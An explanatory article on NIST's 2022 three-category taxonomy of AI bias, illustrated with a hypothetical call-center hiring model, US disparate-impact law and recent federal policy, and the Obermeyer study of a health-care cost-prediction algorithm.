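# Schwartz et al.'s Three Categories of AI Bias and How They Lead to Error in Algorithmic Outputs

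## What bias and error mean for an algorithm's output

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a persistent tendency, in what an AI system produces or in what people do with it, to favour some results or groups of people over others. In March 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz et al., 2022), which divides the many sources of bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the rules and practices of institutions, statistical and computational bias comes from the data and the way a model processes them, and human bias comes from the judgement of the people who build or use a system. How any of these leads to error depends on what counts as an error, which depends on what the output is compared with.

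### From past records to a decision

A call center company, for example, wants to hire people who will do the job well. Its records of 2,000 past hires contain their test scores, previous jobs, and the rating from 0 to 100 that a supervisor gave each of them after a year. These records are the training data. The rating is the label, the recorded answer that the software learns to predict. A learning algorithm uses the records to find a formula that turns each person's application into a number close to the rating they later got, and this formula is the model.

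When someone new applies, the company runs her application through the model and gets a prediction, such as a score of 63. (A "prediction" can also be about the present, such as whether two photographs show the same person.) The company then decides whether to hire her, either by applying a rule someone there has chosen, such as hiring everyone who scores above 60, or by having a recruiter consider the score and use his own judgment.

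The company wants to know how well the applicant would do the job, but nobody can measure this intended quantity directly. Instead, it uses the supervisor's rating as a proxy, meaning a measurable substitute. Proxies are common in this kind of work. In her entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane gives the example of income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, and questions how faithfully such proxies capture what they stand for.

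### Systematic and random error

Suppose for now that each applicant has a true value that the company could look up. An error is then the difference between the prediction and the true value. Random error varies from case to case and averages out to zero. Systematic error makes predictions too high or too low on average, so adding more cases does not cancel it out.

Statisticians reserve the word "bias" for the systematic part:

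bias = E[estimate] − true value

The E stands for expectation, the average over all the estimates that a method could produce. To measure the total error they usually take the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the estimates and the true value. When the true value is fixed, it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The split follows from writing each error as the estimate minus the average estimate, plus the average estimate minus the true value. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the variance, the squared bias and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the estimates' differences from their own average add up to zero.

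Say an applicant's true value is 50. The company trains four versions of a model, each on a different sample of its old records, and does the same with a second kind of model. Treating these four estimates as all that each method could produce, the arithmetic is:

| | Estimates | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 48, 52, 49, 51 | 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
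| Second method | 44, 46, 45, 45 | 45 | −5 | 0.5 | 25.5 |

The second method's estimates vary less, so someone who checked only whether a method's estimates agreed with one another would prefer it. But its squared error is ten times as large as the first method's. Averaging each method's four estimates gives the correct value for the first method and a value 5 points too low for the second.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the training data. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, observe that errors in a large body of records tend to run in different directions and cancel, so that trouble generally starts when they are extreme or when many of them lean one way. One of their examples comes from lawsuits. Junior lawyers who review batches of almost entirely irrelevant documents tend to mark a few as relevant anyway, because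 finding none feels like failing at the job. Hiring more junior lawyers would not help, since they would all lean in the same direction. (The cancelling also works better for labels than for inputs. Random error in an input makes a fitted linear relationship look weaker than it is, and more records do not cure that.)

Predictions about people involve two complications. First, two applicants with identical applications may go on to earn different ratings. No formula can match both, so the spread of outcomes adds a third term to the mean squared error. Second, the average error depends on which people are included. If a model scores half of the applicants 5 points too high and the other half 5 points too low, its average error across all applicants is zero, even though its errors within each half are entirely systematic.

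### Counting wrong decisions

Once the company turns scores into hires and rejections, we can count errors instead of measuring their size. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 60 in each group would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well, hired | 54 | 36 |
| Would do well, rejected | 6 | 24 |
| Would not do well, hired | 6 | 4 |
| Would not do well, rejected | 34 | 36 |

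The trait the model predicts here is doing the job well. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system wrongly flags as having it. It is 15% in group A (6 of 40) and 10% in group B (4 of 40). The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system wrongly passes over. It is 10% in group A (6 of 60) and 40% in group B (24 of 60). The company gets 160 of its 200 decisions right, but this 80% accuracy doesn't show that it turns away good applicants from group B four times as often as good applicants from group A.

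Which of the two rates matters more depends on what happens after a flag. In hiring, a false negative means a capable person misses out on a job, whereas a false positive in fraud detection can freeze an innocent person's account. Equalizing one rate across groups can also make another measure unequal, which is why a criminal risk score looked fair by one test and unfair by another.

A real company could not fill in this table, because the people it rejects never work there and so never get a rating. Its records would not show that the 24 applicants it wrongly rejected from group B were good. To count false negatives, it would need to get outcomes for rejected applicants from another source or estimate them.

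### Four ways an output can be skewed

The simplest case is a model that systematically mispredicts its label. For example, if nearly all the old records come from the day shift, the formula that fits them might score night workers 5 points below the ratings they later earn. The company can detect this with data it already has, by comparing predictions with ratings for the night shift alone, and more records from that shift may well fix it.

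Bias is harder to notice when the model predicts the label well but the label doesn't accurately measure the intended quantity. Suppose supervisors rate employees with foreign accents 5 points lower than colleagues who do the job equally well. A model that predicts ratings perfectly will reproduce that gap, and tests against past ratings will show no error. In the formula, the bias for these employees is zero if the rating is used as the true value and −5 if actual performance is used. More ratings from these supervisors will only help a model reproduce the gap more accurately. The company needs a second measure of performance, such as the share of callers whose problem the employee solved, though that measure may have faults of its own.

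Errors can also fall unequally on groups, as in the table above. This can happen even when the model's bias, in the statistician's sense, is zero for both groups. If the company has few records from group B, its estimates for that group may be right on average but vary widely, and wide variation around a cutoff usually means more wrong decisions about people in that group.

Finally, an output can contain no error and still carry an existing disadvantage forward. In a variation of the example, 60 of the 100 applicants from group A would do well but only 40 of the 100 from group B would, because the one local college that teaches the work refused group B for decades. If the model identifies exactly those people, both error rates are zero in both groups. The company still hires three people from group A for every two from group B, and the people it hires gain experience that will help them in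 later applications. Whether to call this bias depends on what the company should be predicting or rewarding, and further accuracy tests cannot settle that question.

### What people mean by "bias"

Schwartz and colleagues describe three contexts in which "bias" has a distinct meaning: statistical, legal, and cognitive and societal. These resemble their three categories of bias, but the categories sort bias by where it comes from, while the contexts separate the ways different professions talk about it.

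For the statistical context, the paper quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines bias as "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". This works for a laboratory scale, because someone can test it with a weight of known mass. It works badly for the call center, where the only measure of an applicant is a supervisor's rating. If the company treats that rating as the truth, the supervisors' 5-point penalty for accents doesn't count as bias. The error-free model also counts as unbiased under this definition, even though it passes on the college's old exclusions. Schwartz and colleagues consider the statistical view too narrow to cover the full range of risks.

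ISO has since adopted a definition of bias that does not require a known true value. Emory and Grossman cite the 2022 version, a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups" compared with others. This definition is broad enough to cover any useful hiring model, since such a model systematically treats strong and weak applicants differently. Emory and Grossman use a separate term, "positive-tendency bias", for leanings that a system needs in order to work, such as autocorrect's preference for "the" over "teh". Neither definition is very useful until someone specifies what the output is for.

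The cognitive and societal context covers habits of thought and the institutions where people apply them. Schwartz and colleagues point to the assumptions that development teams make about which data to use, where to deploy a system and whether the task needs AI. In the call center, this would include the supervisor's reaction to an accent and the manager's choice of the rating as the label because it was already in the database. Schwartz and colleagues add that such biases are mostly unconscious, so being aware of them does not bring them under control.

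### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US courts generally recognize two forms of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favorably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as a company would if it subtracted 5 points from every woman's score. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intention behind it. Disparate impact is important for algorithms because a model that never receives an applicant's race or sex can still produce very different results for different groups, often without anyone intending it.

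The disparate-impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the executive branch, recounts the history as a critic in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The employer in *Griggs* required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful. In 1991, Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

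When a Title VII claim goes to trial, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule from their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The call center hires 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67, which is below 0.8. It would have to hire 48% of group B to reach the threshold.

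The rule is a crude screen. Hiring 3 of 5 people from one group and 2 of 5 from another gives a ratio of 0.67, the same as hiring 60 of 100 and 40 of 100. The gap in the smaller groups could easily be chance, but in the larger groups chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, and Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice. Disability law often works differently. A person may lose a job because a disability lowers her score on one test, and comparing group averages can miss that.

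The rule also doesn't account for who was qualified. The ratio is 0.67 both in the table, where the company rejects 24 good applicants from group B, and in the example where the model makes no mistakes. A company could pass by hiring 60 people from each group even if it chose the 60 from group B by lottery. These differences emerge, if at all, at the second step, when the employer has to defend the practice. This also makes it hard to accept Emory and Grossman's statement that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. A model can match reality exactly and still fail the four-fifths test, and a plaintiff could still challenge it by identifying an equally effective alternative.

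### US federal policy since 2025

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, called for eliminating it as far as possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory in civil rights enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing it from the department's Title VI regulations, which govern programs that receive federal money.

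The Office of Legal Counsel then concluded, on June 9, 2026, that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who fears liability for unequal outcomes alone will start making decisions by race to keep outcomes even. The office's example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The office reads disparate impact as only a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and ordinary selection procedures are presumed to be related to the job.

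That reading would make it very hard to challenge a label that misses the intended quantity, since a supervisor's rating is a plausible business measure even if supervisors mark some people down unfairly. The 1978 guidelines require more of an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact. The employer must validate the procedure, for instance with data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that this is far too burdensome, and counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one kind of validation study. The burden is real, but finding the accent penalty would take some check of this sort. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* recounts that when the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan in line with the new policy, Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic appointee, denounced the plan and stressed the growing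 use of AI tools in employment decisions and the biases they can contain.

Other agencies followed. In July 2026 the government's personnel agency, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. The same month, the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that in October the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, which does not itself repeal them.

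None of this changes the statute. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the June opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that private lawsuits and state-law claims also survive. A company that hires 60% of one group and 40% of another is now much less likely to hear from a federal agency, but the applicants it rejected can still sue.

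## The 2022 NIST publication and its three categories

NIST set out to sort the origins of AI bias for the people who design, deploy and audit AI systems. Bias can begin in old records, in a formula or in a supervisor's reaction to an accent. A court hearing a disparate-impact case needs to know whether a practice harms a group, but it can usually rule without knowing where the bias began. NIST's guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard.

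### From the 2021 draft to the final version

The project began in 2020 with a literature review and an online workshop. In June 2021, Schwartz, Down and colleagues released a draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on 313 articles, books, reports and news stories. They thought that tackling bias one application at a time would not keep up with the spread of AI, so they organized the subject by three stages that most systems pass through: pre-design, design and development, and deployment. They listed the types of bias in an alphabetical glossary of 37 entries, where "systemic bias" shared an entry with "institutional bias".

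One example in the draft was GRADE, an algorithm that the University of Texas used to evaluate PhD applicants. Nobody had a measure of which applicants would make good students, so the developers trained the model on earlier admissions decisions, and it learned to imitate the admissions officers. Schwartz and colleagues presented this as a problem that the university might have managed during design and development. Readers can tell from this when someone could have caught the problem, but not whether the fault lay in the officers' judgment, the university's rules or the data.

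NIST accepted comments until September 10, 2021, and invited them from people affected by AI as well as people who build it. Twenty civil rights and community groups objected to the whole approach. In *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021), they called the focus on fixing the algorithm "unhelpful and dangerously idealistic". Their main example was crime data. They argued that no unbiased data on American policing exists, so a statistician who finds too many records from heavily policed neighborhoods can't solve the problem by looking for a more balanced dataset. They added that even a technically unbiased tool does harm if the police use it mostly in poor neighborhoods. Public defenders and other advocates, including Brooklyn Defender Services (2021), opposed publication altogether.

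Brendan Quinlivan of CalypsoAI, an AI security company, took the opposite view in a comment that NIST posted online. He wrote that all bias is statistical and that some of it happens to affect society.

Other commenters wanted specific changes, and several appear in the final version. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, disliked the draft's definition of societal bias as "an adaptable byproduct of human cognition". He argued that sexism comes from social hierarchies and isn't merely a byproduct of how people think. Schwartz et al. replaced the definition and put societal bias under systemic bias. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology found some of the glossary's terms too similar and suggested a hierarchical table, and the final version has a tree. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, wanted a fourth stage after deployment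 and continuous evaluation. Schwartz et al. added a fourth stage, called test and evaluation, but it runs alongside the other three.

PEAT (2021), a partnership on accessible workplace technology funded by the US Labor Department, mainly wanted NIST to separate identifying bias, which people can do in much the same way everywhere, from managing it, which depends heavily on the setting. The final version still treats the two together, but it says much more about disability, another of PEAT's concerns.

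When NIST released the final version in March 2022, Schwartz said it differed from the draft mainly in its attention to the social context in which people use AI. An illustration with the release showed an iceberg, with technical biases above the water and human and systemic biases below. Schwartz was the only one of the draft's four authors who also co-wrote the final version.

The list of biases changed less than the iceberg diagram suggests. The final version adapts its definitions of all three categories from the draft's glossary and adds 14 types of bias, nine human and five statistical. It adds no systemic ones, although the civil rights groups had complained most about the systemic part.

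### The four stages

In pre-design, a team decides what problem to solve, whether it needs AI and which data to use. The call center's manager chose supervisors' ratings as the label at this stage. During design and development, engineers select a model, train it and check it before release. Deployment begins when recruiters start using the scores. Test and evaluation continues throughout, and a team that finds a problem should return to pre-design to reconsider the data or the task.

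In Schwartz and colleagues' account, more than one category of bias can affect the same stage of an AI system's development or use. They trace systemic bias to the data and the institution's policies. Statistical and human biases enter while engineers build the model, and poor testing leaves them in place. After release, all of these biases interact with those of the people who use the output.

### Systemic bias

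Schwartz and colleagues define systemic biases as the result of institutional procedures and practices that favor some social groups and disadvantage others. These biases can arise without anyone intending them, when most people follow the existing rules or norms. Institutional racism and sexism are the most common examples, but Schwartz and colleagues also include everyday infrastructure designed without considering people with disabilities.

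This kind of bias enters mainly in pre-design, because the people with power in an organization decide which problem is worth solving and the available data record how institutions behaved in the past. It can also enter later, such as when a police department decides where to deploy a tool or when testers choose which users to test it on.

Bias can reach the output through accurate patterns. Schwartz and colleagues describe a hiring system that uses an applicant's distance from the workplace, because employees with long commutes may be more likely to quit. Suppose that's true at the call center, and that group B lives far away because nearby landlords refused for decades to rent to its members. The model gives them lower scores, and those scores may accurately predict who will quit. Removing group membership from the data wouldn't help much, since a model can often infer race from a zip code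 or gender from browsing history.

Bias can also enter a model through missing data. A model learns little about people an institution has excluded, because they leave few records. PEAT made a similar point about people with disabilities, who may use a system less than others do. If developers train the next version on data from the most active users, it will work poorly for disabled users.

The problem may also come from an institution outside the organization that runs the system. Schwartz and colleagues describe a field test of an online ad for careers in science and technology, which the advertiser meant to be gender-neutral. Women make more household purchasing decisions, so other advertisers pay more to reach them. The ad-placement algorithm minimized cost, so it showed the ad to over 20% more men than women, although an auditor reading the code would probably have found only an instruction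 to save money.

### Statistical and computational bias

Schwartz and colleagues say that statistical and computational biases stem from errors that occur when a sample does not represent the population. These errors are systematic and can occur without any prejudice. They also list other causes, including incorrect data, the treatment of outliers, how engineers fill in missing values, overfitting, and underfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data and underfits when it is too simple to capture the real patterns.

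This list is broader than the definition. Underfitting can produce systematic errors even when the sample is perfect. Suppose that group A makes up 90% of the call center's staff and group B 10%, and that the training data match these shares exactly. The two groups have the same average rating and the same spread of work experience. In group A, each extra year of experience goes with a rating 2 points higher. In group B, it makes no difference, because most members got their experience in unrelated trades. An engineer who fits a single straight line to everyone gets this slope:

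0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points per year

Among applicants with five years less experience than average, the model will score those from group B 9 points too low and those from group A 1 point too high. More data in the same proportions would not change this, but a model with a separate slope for each group would.

The team can introduce statistical bias in pre-design by choosing a poor dataset, and in development by choosing a poor model. Schwartz and colleagues note that missing values may be more common in records about marginalized groups, so an engineer who cleans the data by deleting every incomplete record can remove far more of one group than another. In deployment, the bias appears when the system is applied to people or conditions that were not in its training data.

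Testing can miss these problems if the test data share the same faults. Journalists at BR24, a German public broadcaster, examined a hiring system that supposedly assessed personality from a video of the applicant. Applicants got higher scores when they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them. Changing the background exposed this pattern, but a test on more videos of the same kind might have confirmed it.

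Of the three categories, this one is the most direct source of error in the output, because the formula itself produces the wrong number. Someone with good outcome data can measure the error, as the call center did by checking the night shift separately.

### Human bias

Schwartz and colleagues describe human biases as systematic errors in thought that come from relying on a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which are often useful but can mislead. These biases tend to affect how a person or group interprets information, including an AI system's output, when making a decision or filling in something unknown. In one of NIST's examples, a neighborhood influences whether the authorities consider a resident a suspect.

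Human bias can enter at every stage of an AI system's development and use. In pre-design, a manager picks a familiar label. During development, someone labeling facial expressions relies on her own idea of what anger looks like, and an engineer drops a variable because he already believes it doesn't matter. A tester looks for cases that confirm the system works. After deployment, a recruiter reads too much into a score of 63.

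Bias against foreign accents has different effects depending on whether it enters before or after the model produces its score. If supervisors' bias is in the training data, it can affect applicants who will never meet those supervisors. If the recruiter dislikes accents, the decision can be wrong even when the score is accurate, and testing the software alone will not find the recruiter's bias.

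Schwartz and colleagues doubt that a human reviewer makes a system safe. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had recommended more education about bias and called awareness the first step toward addressing it. That is compatible with the researchers' doubts about awareness, but a company would need to do more than offer its recruiters a training course.

### The tree of 51 types

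Schwartz and colleagues arrange 51 types of bias in a tree. Three are systemic, 24 are statistical and computational, and 24 are human. They took the definitions from recent papers or influential older work and describe the list as "not exhaustive".

Systemic bias consists of historical, societal and institutional bias. Historical bias is bias that a society has built up over time, such as a habit of seeing the world from a Western point of view. Societal bias favors or disfavors people because of a social identity such as race or gender, often through stereotypes. Institutional bias lies in an organization's practices or norms.

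Within the statistical branch, the largest group is "selection and sampling", with 12 types. One of them is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Suppose the call center hires separately for two shifts:

| | Group A hired | Group B hired |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Night shift | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
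| Both shifts | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Group B does better on each shift but much worse overall, because most of its members apply for the shift with fewer openings. The overall ratio is 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold. Whether this is unfair depends on why group B applies for nights, which the table doesn't show.

Uncertainty bias, in the same group, favors people whom the training data represent well. If the company hires only applicants who will almost certainly earn a rating above 60, it can hire one person with a predicted rating of 65 and reject another with the same prediction. The likely range might be 62 to 68 for the first applicant and 55 to 75 for the second, because the training data include fewer people like the second applicant.

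Seven types fall under "use and interpretation". Data dredging means testing so many hypotheses that some look significant by chance. An analyst who checks 200 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 10 to appear to predict good ratings. Activity bias arises when a system learns mostly from its most active users.

The remaining five come under "processing and validation". Amplification bias occurs when a model's predictions are more lopsided than the outcomes it predicts. If 70 of 100 employees with a certain background earned good ratings, a model that always gives the more likely answer will predict a good rating for all 100. Survivorship bias means looking only at the people who got through a selection process. The call center's records have this problem because anyone who quit within a year never got a rating.

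The human category divides biases into group and individual ones. The most familiar of the four group biases is probably the sunk cost fallacy, as when a company releases a flawed system because it has already spent so much on it. Another is groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to avoid disagreeing with colleagues.

The other 20 human types concern individuals. A recruiter shows anchoring bias if she sees an applicant's score first and then adjusts her opinion too little after reading the application. Ranking bias leads people to assume that the top results are the best ones. In mode confusion, someone takes an action that would be right in a different mode of the system. For example, a recruiter might pick the lowest number on a screen of scores because the previous screen showed ranks. Schwartz and colleagues note that mode confusion has caused many deadly accidents.

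### How the categories combine

The authors also lay the categories out in a grid, crossing them with three areas of work: datasets, processes and human factors, and testing. Each area comes with a question. A selection of the entries looks like this:

| | Systemic | Statistical and computational | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets: who counts? | Too few records of marginalized groups; latent variables | Sampling bias; proxies that are easy to measure | Streetlight effect; McNamara fallacy |
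| Processes: what is important? | Automation of inequalities; cultural bias in the model's objective | Likert scales; ecological fallacy; L1 or L2 norm | Groupthink; Rashomon effect |
| Testing: what is right? | Reinforcement of inequalities | Poor cross-validation; survivorship bias | Confirmation bias; automation bias |

The top row is about what gets into the data. Latent variables are facts that a model can infer without being given them, such as race from a zip code. The streetlight effect is the tendency to search only where it is easiest to look, and the McNamara fallacy is the belief that numbers are worth more than other information. All three categories can affect the same dataset. The call center has few records from group B because a college excluded its members, few from the night shift because of how someone drew the sample, and no information on callers' satisfaction because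 the manager trusted the ratings already in the database. Correcting the sample would fix only the shortage of night-shift records.

The middle row covers choices about what a system should value. A Likert scale offers ordered answers such as "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Someone who codes these as 1 to 4 and averages them assumes that the step from poor to fair is the same size as the step from good to excellent. The Rashomon effect occurs when people give different accounts of the same event, as two supervisors might after listening to the same call.

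The choice between the L1 and L2 norm can decide whether an applicant is hired. Suppose five past employees with identical applications earned ratings of 30, 62, 62, 62 and 64. A model that minimizes squared errors, the L2 choice, predicts their mean, which is 56. A model that minimizes absolute errors, the L1 choice, predicts their median, which is 62. Neither prediction is a mistake, but if the company hires everyone with a predicted rating above 60, the next applicant like them gets the job only under the L1 model.

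The ecological fallacy is more contentious. Schwartz and colleagues say it occurs when someone draws a conclusion about an individual from her membership in a group, such as predicting a student's risk of doing badly from her race. Lizzie Kumar of Arthur AI, which sells tools for detecting bias, commented on the draft that many of the inferences machine learning draws from group membership are not fallacies. She is right about the logic, because a group average can improve a prediction about a member of the group when nothing better is available. The main objection to using race this way is that it is unfair, and calling it a fallacy obscures that.

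In the bottom row, cross-validation means repeatedly training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The human entries concern testers who see what they expect or trust the machine too readily. The systemic entries fit less well here. One is that widespread use of ride-sharing or self-driving cars may change public policies in ways that affect people differently depending on how much they use these services. This results from using AI, so testing a model before release would be unlikely to reveal it.

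### Flaws in the glossary

Three pairs among the 51 types have the same or nearly the same definition. "Concept drift" and "emergent bias" are both defined as the use of a system outside its planned domain. "Inherited bias" and "error propagation" are both defined as one model passing a biased output to another. "Annotator reporting bias" and "human reporting bias" share their main sentence, but the first adds a note. In the draft, each pair had a single joint entry. Schwartz and colleagues apparently split these entries to build the tree without writing new definitions. Merging them again leaves 48 types, of which 22 are statistical and 23 human.

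Two of the shared definitions also differ from the usual meanings of their terms. In machine learning, concept drift usually means a change over time in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. If the call center moves from phone calls to text chat, the traits that make a good employee change, even though the company is still using the model to hire call center staff. The definition of the two reporting biases describes people who rely on automation instead of searching for information themselves. That is automation bias, which appears twice in the grid but has no glossary entry, though there is one for the similar "automation complacency". Reporting bias usually means something else, such as people's tendency to write about unusual events and leave out the obvious.

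"Deployment bias" has two meanings. In the main text, it happens when people use a model in ways its developers did not intend. For example, several cities used an algorithm as a full assessment tool when it was meant only for prescreening homeless people for housing, and its developers began phasing it out. In the glossary, it happens when people use a system as a decision aid, because they may act on its predictions in ways the model doesn't account for. A recruiter who ignores low scores for graduates of his old college fits only the second meaning, since the company intended recruiters to use their own judgment.

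The systemic branch has a similar problem on a larger scale. Schwartz and colleagues write that systemic bias is also known as institutional or historical bias, but in the tree these are two of the three subtypes of systemic bias. An auditor who finds institutional bias can't tell whether she has covered the whole category or only one subtype.

One commenter, Michael Magrath of the digital security company OneSpan, could not find the definition of bias as a deviation "from the truth" in the ISO standard that the draft cited. The authors kept the definition anyway. These faults make the glossary unreliable as a checklist and the number of types in each branch a poor guide to the branch's importance, but they do not undermine the distinction between the three categories.

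### The categories in later NIST guidance

NIST released the 2022 publication in the same week as the first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The final framework, released in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

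The framework keeps the three categories with small changes, calling them "systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive". The last covers how people perceive information from an AI system and how they think about the system's purpose. The new name suits anchoring and confirmation bias, but it suits some of the group biases in the 2022 tree less well. In funding bias, for example, researchers report skewed results to satisfy a sponsor, and they may do so knowingly. The framework leaves out the tree and refers readers to the 2022 publication for details.

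In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including "harmful bias and homogenization". The profile mentions systemic bias and the effects of unrepresentative training data, but it does not organize this risk by the three categories. Homogenization, in which outputs become too similar, has no obvious place in the 2022 taxonomy. If every call center in a city used the same model to score applicants, someone it underrated might not get hired at any of them. If they used ten different models, each equally inaccurate, some would probably score her fairly.

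### "Ideological bias" in federal policy

The Trump administration has since directed NIST's attention to a different kind of bias. In March 2025 Wired reported on a new agreement for outside researchers working with NIST's then AI Safety Institute. The previous agreement had encouraged them to help find and fix discriminatory behavior in models, including behavior related to race, gender and age. The new one dropped "AI fairness" from the skills that NIST sought and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority.

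On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which tells NIST to revise the Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The passage that defines the three categories mentions none of these subjects, but elsewhere the framework recommends that organizations prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. The 2022 publication makes a similar argument, citing research in which developers from similar backgrounds made similar mistakes.

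On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets out two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts.

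The order's best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. According to the order, developers were to blame for putting DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. The three categories could fairly easily cover this case as a systematic error that began with people's decisions about how to train a model or with their company's norms. But the NIST publication mostly addresses systems that disadvantage social groups, whereas the order addresses political slant in a model's output. A résumé screener that rejects good applicants from group B four times as often as good applicants from group A can be free of ideological bias in the order's sense, and the order does not cover it at all if it is not a language model.

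The Action Plan set no deadline for revising the framework. In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST still described it on its website as "being updated".

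## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals provide a well-documented case of a label that fails to measure what it was meant to. Many run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to help decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

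Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science*. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs, but this team also had its inputs, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the source of the bias.

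### How the algorithm chose patients

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. Many appeared in more than one year, so there were about 100,000 yearly records. All the patients had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65.

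Each year, the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims data from the year before, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications, procedures and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending for the coming year, and the hospital treated this prediction as a measure of health risk. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who were above the 55th percentile.

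The hospital wanted to know which patients would benefit most from the program. That depends on how each patient would do with the extra care and without it, and nobody can observe both. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers use future cost as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues accepted the assumption about benefit and tested whether cost was a good measure of need.

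### Sicker at the same score

To measure illness independently of the score, the researchers used electronic health records to count each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, in the year the algorithm's prediction covered. They then compared Black and white patients who had the same score.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier clinical research to calculate that the blood pressure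 gap implies a 7.6% difference in overall mortality and the HbA1c gap implies a 30% difference.

The laboratory results are important because a count of diagnoses would understate the gap if Black patients' conditions went undiagnosed more often. Doctors can only diagnose people who come to see them. A blood test also requires a visit, but it doesn't depend on a doctor's judgment in the same way.

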